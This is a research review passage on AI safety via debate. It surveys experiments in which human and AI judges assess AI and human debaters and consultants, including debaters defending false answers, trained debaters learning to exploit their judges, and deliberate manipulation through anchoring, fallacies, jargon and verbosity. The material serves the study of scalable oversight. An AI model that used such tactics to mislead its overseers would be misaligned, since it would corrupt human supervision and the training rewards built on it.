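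Weighting the two sides equally corresponds to assigning them at random. The other option is to assume that an agent tends to choose whichever answer scores higher. If D is the agent score difference, the agent argues for the true answer with probability e^(D/β) / (1 + e^(D/β)), where a smaller β means a stronger response to the reward. In the example where D is 0.29, an agent with β = 1 would choose the true answer 57% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 would choose it about 95% of the time. As β approaches zero, the probability that the agent chooses the higher-scoring answer approaches 1.

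Researchers can plot the agent score difference against the expected agent score for several agents. If agents with higher expected scores also have larger differences, more persuasive agents gain more from being honest. Sudhir and colleagues hope to extend such a trend to future models, but they acknowledge that it may not hold for superhuman ones.

Khan and colleagues had earlier looked for the same trend with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare skill. A debater rated 400 points above its opponent should win about ten debates for each one it loses. The researchers rated each debater separately for defending correct and incorrect answers, and took the gap between the two ratings as the advantage of being right. In debates about hidden stories, this gap was larger for more persuasive debaters. Consultants, by contrast, improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones when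 the researchers selected their most persuasive arguments.

The result for debate did not hold on every kind of task. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that defending the truth was often an advantage, but that this advantage grew with debater skill only on questions about a text hidden from the judge, not on questions where everyone saw the same material. Debate is ultimately meant for questions where everyone sees the same material, so this finding weakens any forecast based on hidden texts.

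### The 2025 benchmark experiment

Sudhir and colleagues tested their measures on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer to each. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model with no calculator. The five agent set-ups were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The researchers left out DeepSeek-V3 with a calculator because it used tools unreliably.

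They compared debate, consultancy, a judge working alone, and a protocol they call Propaganda, in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and can't ask questions. Propaganda is a simplified stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The debates had simultaneous or sequential turns, and in the consultancies either the judge or the consultant spoke first. Each debate and consultancy had two or four turns.

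For the results, they replaced the log score with a Brier score that counts the error on both answers, because a log score becomes infinite when the judge assigns an answer zero probability. With the Brier score, the agent score difference is at most 2. They also calculated an expected judge score, with a maximum of zero, which measures how accurate the judge's beliefs would be if the agent tended toward the answer that gives it the higher score.

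| Protocol | Agent score difference | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | −0.158 to −0.142 |
| Judge alone | 1.235 | −0.238 |
| Propaganda | 1.229 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | −0.629 to −0.545 |

Debate did best on both measures, but its lead over the judge working alone was small. Neither the number of turns nor their order made a significant difference. With this Brier score, the agent score difference in a debate between identical debaters is 4p − 2, where p is the judge's average credence in the true answer. The same formula applies to the judge alone. A difference of 1.235 therefore means an average credence of about 81%, and 1.423 means about 86%. The improvement amounts to turning three to five completely wrong judgments in every 100 into completely right ones. Sudhir and colleagues report no margins of error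 for these averages and call the experiment small and demonstrative.

The judge already did well alone, which left debate little room to help. The calculators probably didn't matter much either, because the instructions for writing wrong answers called for conceptual mistakes, such as subtracting the wrong quantity, rather than arithmetic slips, and a calculator doesn't show which quantity to subtract.

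Consultancy's score was less than a third of the score for the judge alone. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that letting the judge question the agent made the judge easier to manipulate, since that is the main difference between consultancy and Propaganda. But they also gave consultants different instructions, which may explain some of the gap. They told consultants that their only goal was to convince the judge, and that it didn't matter whether their answer or arguments were correct. They told the other agents to argue as well as possible for the assigned answer and to look for an interpretation that would make it right.

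In debate, the agent score difference rose with the expected agent score, which Sudhir and colleagues take as a sign that debate will keep encouraging honesty as models improve. The relationship is at least partly built into the formulas, because both scores depend on the same judge's credence when identical debaters face each other. With their Brier score and β = 1, a judge who gives the true answer 50% credence produces an agent score difference of 0 and an expected agent score of −0.50. At 75%, these become 1 and −0.39, and at 100% they become 2 and −0.24. Both scores rise when the judge becomes surer of the truth, whatever the reason. The trend also comes from only five agent set-ups, so it is weak evidence about future models.

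All the models in the experiment date from 2024 and lied only because the researchers told them to, and a model that lies on instruction may lie poorly. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 consultants defending the wrong answer fooled human judges 13% of the time, while human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. A protocol can thus appear to favour honesty because the liars are weak. A model trained to win might find better lies, and Carro and colleagues noted in 2026 that debaters in recent training experiments had learned to exploit their judges.

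### Overconfident judges and two kinds of mistake

Judge accuracy doesn't account for confidence, so a verdict at 51% counts as much as one at 99%. In Michael and colleagues' debates between copies of GPT-4, human judges were right 78% of the time. If they had reported 78% confidence every time, they would have averaged −0.76 on the base-2 log score. They actually averaged −1.20, worse than the −1 they would have scored by reporting 50% at the start. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for less than 0.2 of the shortfall from −0.76. Most of the rest comes from poor calibration, meaning their stated confidence did not match how often they were right.

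If judges are well calibrated, a supervisor can use their confidence to decide which verdicts to trust. When Khan and colleagues set aside human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and the remaining verdicts were 94% accurate.

The agent score difference doesn't solve this problem, and in debate it can even favour overconfidence. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time. Under the Brier version, the average difference is 0.32 if the judge always reports 70% confidence, and 0.80 if the judge always claims certainty. The certain judge creates a stronger average incentive for honesty because the debaters' rewards differ more, but is certain of a false answer in 30% of debates. Scoring the judge with a proper scoring rule would reveal this overconfidence, so it makes sense to report that score alongside the agent score difference.

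Neither measure distinguishes accepting a wrong answer from rejecting a right one. Suppose one judge accepts 95% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, while another accepts 55% and 5%. The first judge accepts nine times as many wrong answers, but both are 75% accurate when sides are evenly assigned, and both give an agent score difference of 0.50 if the agent earns a point per favourable verdict.

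*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejection only withholds a reward. In the pairings of models where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. The paper uses macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well judges identify right and wrong answers, because a judge who nearly always gives the same verdict can score well on plain accuracy.

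Making judges more suspicious doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a prompt that encouraged scepticism led the judge to reject many more right answers without a matching fall in the wrong answers it accepted. Looking at the two error rates separately makes this easy to see.

Averages can also hide rare failures. Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the questions with the lowest agent score differences, because a superhuman system might need to get only one piece of vulnerable code past its judge. A judge can get worse during training as the debaters adapt, so Kenton and colleagues kept measuring the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers in their 2026 experiment. They suggest that the model's final accuracy may depend more on how fast this correlation falls than on how high it is.

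## Human judges who cannot see the source text

Much of the evidence on human judges comes from a single task, in which debaters who have read a story argue over a question about it before a judge who hasn't read it. The stories and questions come from QuALITY, a public reading-comprehension test. Most of the stories are old science fiction, about 5,000 words long, which few judges will have read. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. The debate experiments use the right answer and a wrong one that earlier readers found tempting.

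The findings changed between 2022 and 2024. In the first two experiments, reading arguments for both answers did not make judges more accurate. In the next two, judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

### One and two turns of argument

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for answers to questions about the stories. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Writers earned $18 per story, plus a smaller bonus for winning. Each time a judge chose their answer, they got 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

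The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question. They could skim the story in that time, so the text was not fully hidden. They had only the story for some questions, the story and quotations for others, and the story, quotations and arguments for the rest.

With the story alone, judges answered 62.5% to 70.2% of questions correctly, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. With the quotations, they answered 72.3% to 74.0% correctly, and when they also had the arguments, 67.7% to 71.7%. The quotations helped, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further and may have slightly reduced it.

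Judges also responded to features that have little to do with truth. Ten extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it defended, and an extra quotation made them 4.2 points more likely. Of 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as misleading. Their distrust was reasonable, since half the arguments defended wrong answers, but it also meant they missed any help from the good arguments.

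The writers had worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in an opposing argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also gave judges up to five minutes per judgment and kept only the better half of the 32 judges they tried out.

One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was to deliver them to bounty hunters. The dishonest side took a remark about the ship's "masters" as a hint that they were bounty hunters. The honest side correctly replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation could prove that. In its own rebuttal, the dishonest side called the argument for the right answer deceptive. The debate ended there, so nobody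 could ask the dishonest side to quote a line about bounty hunters.

Judges in this experiment could abstain, but the initial bonuses made abstaining worthwhile only if they were less than 60% sure. After both rounds of argument, they got 72.2% of questions right and 20.7% wrong. With only the story and the quotations, they got 74.8% right and 17.5% wrong. When the researchers changed the bonuses to encourage more caution, judges got about 13% wrong with or without arguments. None of the differences between reading and not reading the arguments was statistically significant.

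Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers gave a sample of the arguments and rebuttals an average rating of over 7 out of 10, and judged that at least 85% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the opposing argument. However, they suspected that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were partly matters of opinion.

### Debates that continue until the judge is satisfied

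Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Their judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. They could question the debaters and extend the debate, for a small deduction from their score. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers.

Verifying quotations kept debaters from inventing evidence unnoticed, but it confirmed only that the words were in the story. In the *Cool War* debate, the main evidence for the wrong answer was a genuine quotation, Pashkov's line about disturbances near the United States.

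The researchers also ran sessions in which GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters and consultants. People judged all of them.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters |

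With human experts, debate was ten percentage points more accurate than consultancy and took fewer rounds. The evidence for this gap is fairly thin. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would turn up about 4% of the time, or 5% after adjusting for which judges took part. The mix of participants also differed between the conditions, because consultancy began only in June 2023, four months after the debates.

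The accuracy figures imply about 25 wrong verdicts in each of the two human conditions, and Michael and colleagues examined what caused each one. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater did not use important evidence when it was needed, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. In a third of them, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody could challenge the judge's latest reasoning.

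Some of these errors seem easy to prevent, for example by requiring another round whenever the judge changes sides. More skilled debaters would also make better use of their evidence. But in a consultancy, a more skilled liar would hide the evidence more effectively, so that problem should get worse as AI systems improve.

Debate between copies of GPT-4 was no better than consultancy. The GPT-4 debaters quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. In their version of the *Cool War* debate, both sides relied on Pashkov's line about disturbances round after round, while the judge's estimate stayed at 50%. One debater later quoted the passage about the planted invoice, which had settled the human debate. Its opponent quoted the same passage and claimed that it showed Pashkov making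 trouble for the Americans.

### Model debaters in front of people and models

Khan and colleagues got much better results from AI debaters. In each of three rounds, both sides wrote at the same time, with a limit of 150 words. Consultants again had twice that limit.

The debaters marked their quotations. A program labelled each one verified if it matched the story exactly, apart from punctuation and capital letters, and unverified if it did not. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations, but the AI judges sometimes accepted unverified ones. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker models were more likely to make quotations up.

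In the main human experiment, 21 judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Khan and colleagues had picked these judges from a group of 30 by how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, without checking their answers against the answer key. The AI judge in the table is GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the debater and the consultant.

| What the judge had | Human accuracy | AI accuracy |
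|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | at least 89% | 92.5% |

The human figure for the full story is estimated from QuALITY's own readers. The AI judge scored 48%, about what guessing would give, so it apparently could not answer from memory of the stories.

Consultancy helped the AI judge very little. Julian Michael notes in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. An accuracy of 54% is consistent with accepting 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones. Much of debate's 22-point lead with the AI judge therefore comes from how readily that judge accepted wrong answers in consultancy, so the ten-point lead with human judges is better evidence for debate.

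People made fewer mistakes in debate, but the causes were similar to those in the 2023 experiment. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not extract key evidence from the dishonest consultant. Pooling several people's verdicts on the same question, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. It isn't clear whether pooling mainly corrected the judges' mistakes or the debaters', because different judges could read different debates on the same question.

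The human judges tended to be underconfident in debates, while the AI judge was consistently overconfident. The AI judge sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and was more than 98% confident both times. Michael and colleagues' human judges had been overconfident when nearly certain, as they were right 88% of the time when they reported at least 95% confidence after a human debate. People judging debates about stories are therefore not reliably cautious, and their calibration may depend on the questions and on how researchers ask for confidence.

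Khan and colleagues' better results may owe more to differences in the instructions, the choice of questions or the fixed number of rounds than to a newer model. Their first trial with people used GPT-4 with a 32,000-token context window, as Michael and colleagues had, and no method for selecting better arguments. Across all their trials with GPT-4 models, accuracy was between 86% and 92% in debates in which judges asked no questions, and debate beat consultancy whenever they compared the two.

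### Selecting more persuasive arguments

Khan and colleagues also tested whether judges become more or less accurate as debaters get better at winning. They made debaters more persuasive mainly through best-of-N selection, which doesn't change the model itself. With N = 16, one turn works as follows:

1. The debater writes 16 versions of its argument, and the program checks their quotations.
2. A second model, which cannot see the story, reads each version next to a stock reply: "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong."
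3. This model estimates how likely it would be to choose the debater's answer after reading each version.
4. The version with the highest estimate goes into the debate, and the researchers discard the other 15.

Best-of-N never uses the answer key, so it selects arguments that are likely to persuade a judge, whether or not the answer they defend is true. In a second method, a critic that can see the story suggests improvements and the debater rewrites its argument. This also helped, but less than best-of-N.

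The researchers created 20 debaters from four language models and rated them in a tournament with an AI judge. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 different questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. This held for three different AI judges, so the result wasn't specific to the model that had selected the arguments. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultants became better at winning.

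Best-of-N probably helps an honest debater find stronger quotations, which the dishonest debater then has to answer. A dishonest consultant has no opponent. Khan and colleagues also suggest that ordinary training had already made these models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, which would leave best-of-N more room to improve arguments for wrong answers. In consultancy, this mainly helps the dishonest side.

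The experiments with people support the same conclusion. In Michael and colleagues' study, replacing GPT-4 with skilled human experts raised judges' accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. When Khan and colleagues had people judge two weaker AI debaters, the judges were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo. Their accuracy was very similar with both weaker debaters, although AI judges had rated one 139 points above the other. People and AI judges evidently find different things persuasive, so a rating from AI judges is only a rough guide to how a debater will affect people.

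Selecting among 16 drafts is also a mild form of optimisation, because it picks the most misleading argument a model already tends to write without teaching it new ways to mislead. With GPT-4-Turbo, going from 16 drafts to 32 did not increase persuasiveness further. Training a debater over many rounds optimises much more strongly for winning, so the favourable trend may not continue.

The models also often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which makes a judge look more accurate without testing debate. Khan and colleagues reduced these concessions by rewriting the models' instructions and choosing the most tempting wrong answers. A long story usually contains some quotations that support such answers.

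### Why the first studies found no gain

The four experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | One turn, 2022 | Two turns, 2022 | Human debaters, 2023 | AI debaters, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's view of the story | Full text for 90 seconds | Full text for up to 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Rounds | 1 | 2 | Judge decides | 3 |
| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes | In some debates |
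| Judge learns the result | After each question | After each question | After each debate | Only during training |
| Main comparison | Same story and quotations, no arguments | Same story and quotations, no arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy |
| Effect on human accuracy | None | None | +10 points | +10 points |

Feedback probably doesn't explain why the two studies got different results. Parrish and colleagues told their judges after every question whether they had been right, but the arguments didn't help. Debate did help the judges in Khan and colleagues' study, who got no feedback after training.

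Michael and colleagues thought that letting judges ask questions had probably made their debates more useful. Khan and colleagues later found that human judges were equally accurate with and without questions. This surprised them, because a judge who asks questions can steer the debate toward whatever is unclear. Questions may matter more when debaters are careless or when a judge has misunderstood something, as in the *Cool War* debate, but judges can benefit from debate without them.

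Michael and colleagues also stressed length, because a debater who lies risks exposure in the next round if the debate can always continue. The evidence from AI judges doesn't support a large effect of length. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and Arnesen and colleagues found an AI judge equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. People may make better use of a long exchange. None of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% wanted more than three rounds.

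All four experiments used quotations, so quotations alone can't explain the difference in results. The experiments differed in whether judges in the comparison condition saw the same quotations as judges in the debate condition. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the quotations from both sides and can skim the story. The later experiments tested whether a judge does better with two opposing experts than with one who may be hiding the evidence. Debate could easily help in the second situation even if arguments don't help in the first.

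In the one-turn experiment, judges with both quotations and arguments were between 1.0 and 5.2 points more accurate than judges who had only the story, so even that experiment looks better for debate if the quotations count as part of the debate. The later studies are therefore consistent with the finding that arguments add little to good quotations, and they show that having an opponent helps when the judge depends on the experts for evidence.

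### Finding evidence or helping the judge reason

If judges rely mainly on the quotations, debate on this task may be little more than a way of searching a text. The judge could perhaps decide just as well from the lines the two debaters find, without their arguments.

Khan and colleagues had an AI judge decide debates in which the debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because the dishonest side could make up a version of the story that suited its answer. It was most accurate with quotations alone, and adding arguments to them helped the dishonest side. People seem to judge similarly, since 81% of those surveyed said they relied mostly on quotations.

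Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with double consultancy, in which the judge sees arguments from both sides but neither side responds to the other. Their results suggest that the judge gains more from seeing both sides than from seeing them reply to each other. These results are for an AI judge and for debaters trained to win.

| Questions | One consultant | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
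| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant, on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, adding a second consultant produced almost all of that gain. On hard questions, it produced 5.3 points, and letting the two sides respond to each other added another 3.7. Refutation may therefore help more on hard questions, though the effect is small.

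Still, debate does more than show judges a large amount of text. Michael and colleagues' human consultants revealed 5.8% of the average story and their debaters only 3.5%, yet judges were more accurate after the debates. An opponent brings up passages that a dishonest consultant would leave out. Michael and colleagues also suggest that debaters need to quote less because judges can give some credit to claims the other side doesn't refute.

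Judges also have to work out what the quotations mean. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) argues that hiding the text forces the judge to rely on the quality of the arguments, which makes the outcome more sensitive to reasoning skill. That is plausible for questions about a character's motives, where the same line can support either answer, but some debates on those questions failed. In 26% of Khan and colleagues' failed debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text.

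The objection is therefore mostly right about what these experiments measure. They show that competition helps a judge get relevant evidence from people or models that have it, but they give little reason to think debate helps a judge follow reasoning that would otherwise be too hard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, calls the judge in this design "artificially limited" and notes that debate's advantage over asking a weak AI judge largely disappears when no text is hidden.

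Verified quotations also require a source that both sides accept as authoritative. Khan and colleagues expect debates in other fields to need other kinds of checkable evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. A strong model may also know things it can't cite a source for. The judge would then have only the arguments to go on, the condition in which Khan and colleagues' AI judge did worst.

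## Human judges with prior beliefs and manipulative arguments

Judges of debates about old science fiction start out close to neutral, because few people have an opinion on questions such as why Pashkov sold arms to the Cubans. But many judges will have made up their minds about a question such as whether a vaccine works before the debate begins. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in the human supervision of AI. Such biases make judge hacking possible.

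### Disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change

In a 2025 experiment, people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs judged factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They talked either with two AI advisers arguing opposite sides or with a single adviser. GPT-4o played all the advisers.

Judges were 4% to 10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. On the COVID-19 claims, debate's advantage was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics, so debate also helped people who began with the wrong view of a claim.

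It is less certain that debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptics. The two groups were about equally accurate after a debate. Mainstream judges gained more from debate because they did worse than sceptics after consultancy, and that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). The apparent difference between the two protocols in how much prior beliefs mattered could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

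The advisers seldom used stories or appeals to emotion. Their most common tactic was to present conflicting evidence, which debaters did more often than consultants. But the advisers were ordinary models following instructions, and nobody had trained them to persuade this kind of judge.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues used a similar design in their 2026 study of 507 people, with topics that few participants would know well. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in each pair. About half the participants in each condition began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

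Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The other statement in that pair, that the policy restricted an existing market, is true. Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and did not know what the judge believed. Each person judged only one debate, so their judgment could not be affected by what they learned in another.

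| What participants did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate on the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The last two rows give accuracy after the debate but before the discussion. Only the gain in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). Consultancy increased people's confidence but not their accuracy.

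The gain of 16 points probably overstates the effect. In the first row, 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. This group happened to start well below the others, so its score would have risen toward 50% even if people had merely guessed again. Across all three groups that read a debate on the question they had to answer, about 48% were correct before and 59% after. That gain of about ten points is still substantial and similar to debate's lead over consultancy in the experiments with hidden stories.

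The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker here. Final accuracy was 57.6% after debates and 48.8% after consultancies. With groups of this size, a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good.

Accuracy of 57.6% also means that 39 of the 92 judges chose the wrong answer. If a developer used these verdicts as rewards, the debater defending the false statement would win about 42% of the time. Discarding the less confident verdicts helped less here than in Khan and colleagues' story debates. Among people who had read a debate either alone or before discussing it with others, 61.3% of verdicts were correct. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75.0%, but left just 27.6% of the verdicts.

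People who were unsure before the debate seemed to gain about four percentage points more from it than confident people did. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with firm beliefs being harder to correct.

The second row of the table reports a test of whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. After reading the debate about US policy, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had persuaded them that supersonic airliners existed, they should find the first answer more plausible. Participants got 58.4% of these related questions right, almost the same as when the question matched the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the result was not significantly above chance, and the difference between the two conditions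 could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment was too small to distinguish full transfer from none.

One rule of these debates may have helped the honest side. Debaters had to argue in line with the broad true or false belief behind their statement, so the debater with the false statement about US policy had to defend the idea that supersonic airliners never existed. The rule kept the debaters from drifting toward the same position in different words, but it also forced the dishonest side to defend a bigger falsehood than it needed to. A dishonest debater free to choose would probably defend the narrowest claim it could. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no domain experts checked them.

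### Believing that the AI system is usually right

Judges may also have beliefs about the AI system itself. In most debate experiments, they know that each side is equally likely to be right. A person who uses a capable model every day knows that it is right much more than half the time, and may stop looking for mistakes.

In *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They read an answer written by GPT-4 and could check it online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to research. The suggestions gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong.

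An earlier trial with 192 people came closer to debate. The participants chatted with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, about difficult questions, and half of them also saw its arguments for each of the two answers. People who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw the arguments were right 73% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting its answers.

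A judge can look skilled without catching any errors. *Confirmation bias* points out that a person who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can outperform both the model and an unaided person. This may explain some of the encouraging results from earlier work in which people questioned a language model freely. On questions where the judge knows nothing, this strategy means believing everything the model says, like the judge in OpenTrust. None of these experiments tested a debate with several turns, so they show how strongly judges can tend to defer, but not whether an opponent would overcome that tendency.

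### Model judges on the same science debates

Carro and colleagues also showed their science debates to eight language models. In one set of runs, the models had no instructions about what to believe. In another, the researchers told each model to answer as someone with either the correct or the false general belief, so that about half its answers started out wrong. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

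| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% to 79% | 52% to 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% to 90%* | 52% to 53% |
| GPT-4o | 86% to 85% | 54% to 61%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% to 91% | 50% to 60%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% to 96% | 53% to 54% |

All three small open models were less accurate when they judged without an assigned belief. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell the most, from 72% to 48%.

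Debate between two opposing debaters made Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, slightly more likely to answer in line with its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it started with the correct belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it started with the false one. Consultancy, in which a single consultant argues to the judge, made it less likely to answer in line with that belief, whether the belief was right or wrong. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it started with the correct belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it started with the false one.

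The contrast with people is a reason not to assume that a protocol that helps people will also help models, but it doesn't show that people are the better judges. Without assigned beliefs, the models in the table had little room to improve. They were much more accurate than people both before and after the debate, probably because they had learned the relevant facts in training. With assigned beliefs, they were told to speak from a certain perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Their failure to change may reflect how they weighed those two instructions more than how they responded to the arguments.

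Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and least when the judge must revise an existing belief. That fits the models' results and the success of debates about stories hidden from the judge. It also suggests that debate may help human judges less on controversial questions, where they may already know the relevant facts and the difficulty is getting them to weigh those facts fairly.

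### Arguments designed to exploit the judge

The debaters in these experiments argued fairly conventionally. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the effect of one side deliberately using a manipulative style. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often blamed. The debaters each gave one speech per stage, first describing the case to a judge who had not read the story, then arguing their side, and finally giving rebuttals.

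For each story, the researchers wrote one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, for a total of 68 debates. They applied each of four techniques to each side, in two versions. Because the manipulation sometimes supported the right side and sometimes the wrong one, they could separate its effect from the effect of being right. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a small bonus if they named the culprit.

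| Technique | What the manipulating side did | Shift toward that side | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Changed where it placed known facts, to exploit the pull of first impressions | 9.2 points | 0.105 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a straw man | 7.1 points | 0.201 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 points | 0.201 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length and added a supporting reason | 11.1 points | 0.052 |

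Taken together, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single technique had a statistically significant effect, which is unsurprising because only about 80 people were due to judge debates with each one. The four estimates are too similar to show which technique affects verdicts most. The largest estimate, for longer speeches, is also the hardest to interpret because those speeches contained an extra reason, which a judge may reasonably give some weight.

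The researchers first showed each manipulated debate to six language models. They kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulating side and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of manipulation already tested on other judges, not the average effect of using jargon or fallacies in a debate. Training a debater to win selects arguments in a similar way, but many more times and against the actual judge, so this estimate may be more relevant to trained debaters than an average would be.

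A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulating side's arguments and rebuttal, and left the other side's speeches unchanged from the ordinary debate. If the manipulating side introduced a false dilemma, the opponent's rebuttal could not point it out, because that rebuttal answered an earlier version without the fallacy. The experiment therefore shows that judges are vulnerable when nobody exposes the manipulation, but not how much a good reply would help.

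Recognising the manipulation may offer some protection. The 88 people who correctly said which side was manipulating chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people were asked about manipulation after giving their verdict, and they may be quicker to notice tricks on the side they have just rejected. Only 30% identified the manipulating side, and only 11% identified the technique.

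Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second, so they sided with the first speaker about 60% of the time in both cases. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain some of this pattern. Judges were right 52% of the time on average across the two orders. In these debates, being right gained a debater about two percentage points over an even chance of winning, while manipulating the judge gained 8.6.

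Of the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges toward such evidence, or giving them a checklist, as researchers have proposed for courtroom judges. It is unclear whether this would work, because people who were already reasoning well may have been more likely to mention the physical evidence.

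### Random and systematic errors

When debaters are rewarded for winning, a judge's errors distort the reward in different ways depending on whether debaters can predict them. If a judge gives the wrong verdict 42% of the time, entirely at random, a debater defending the true answer wins 58% of its debates. Neither debater can change the judge's error rate, so the best strategy is still to defend the true answer. The training signal is weak, but averaging over a few hundred debates makes it clear.

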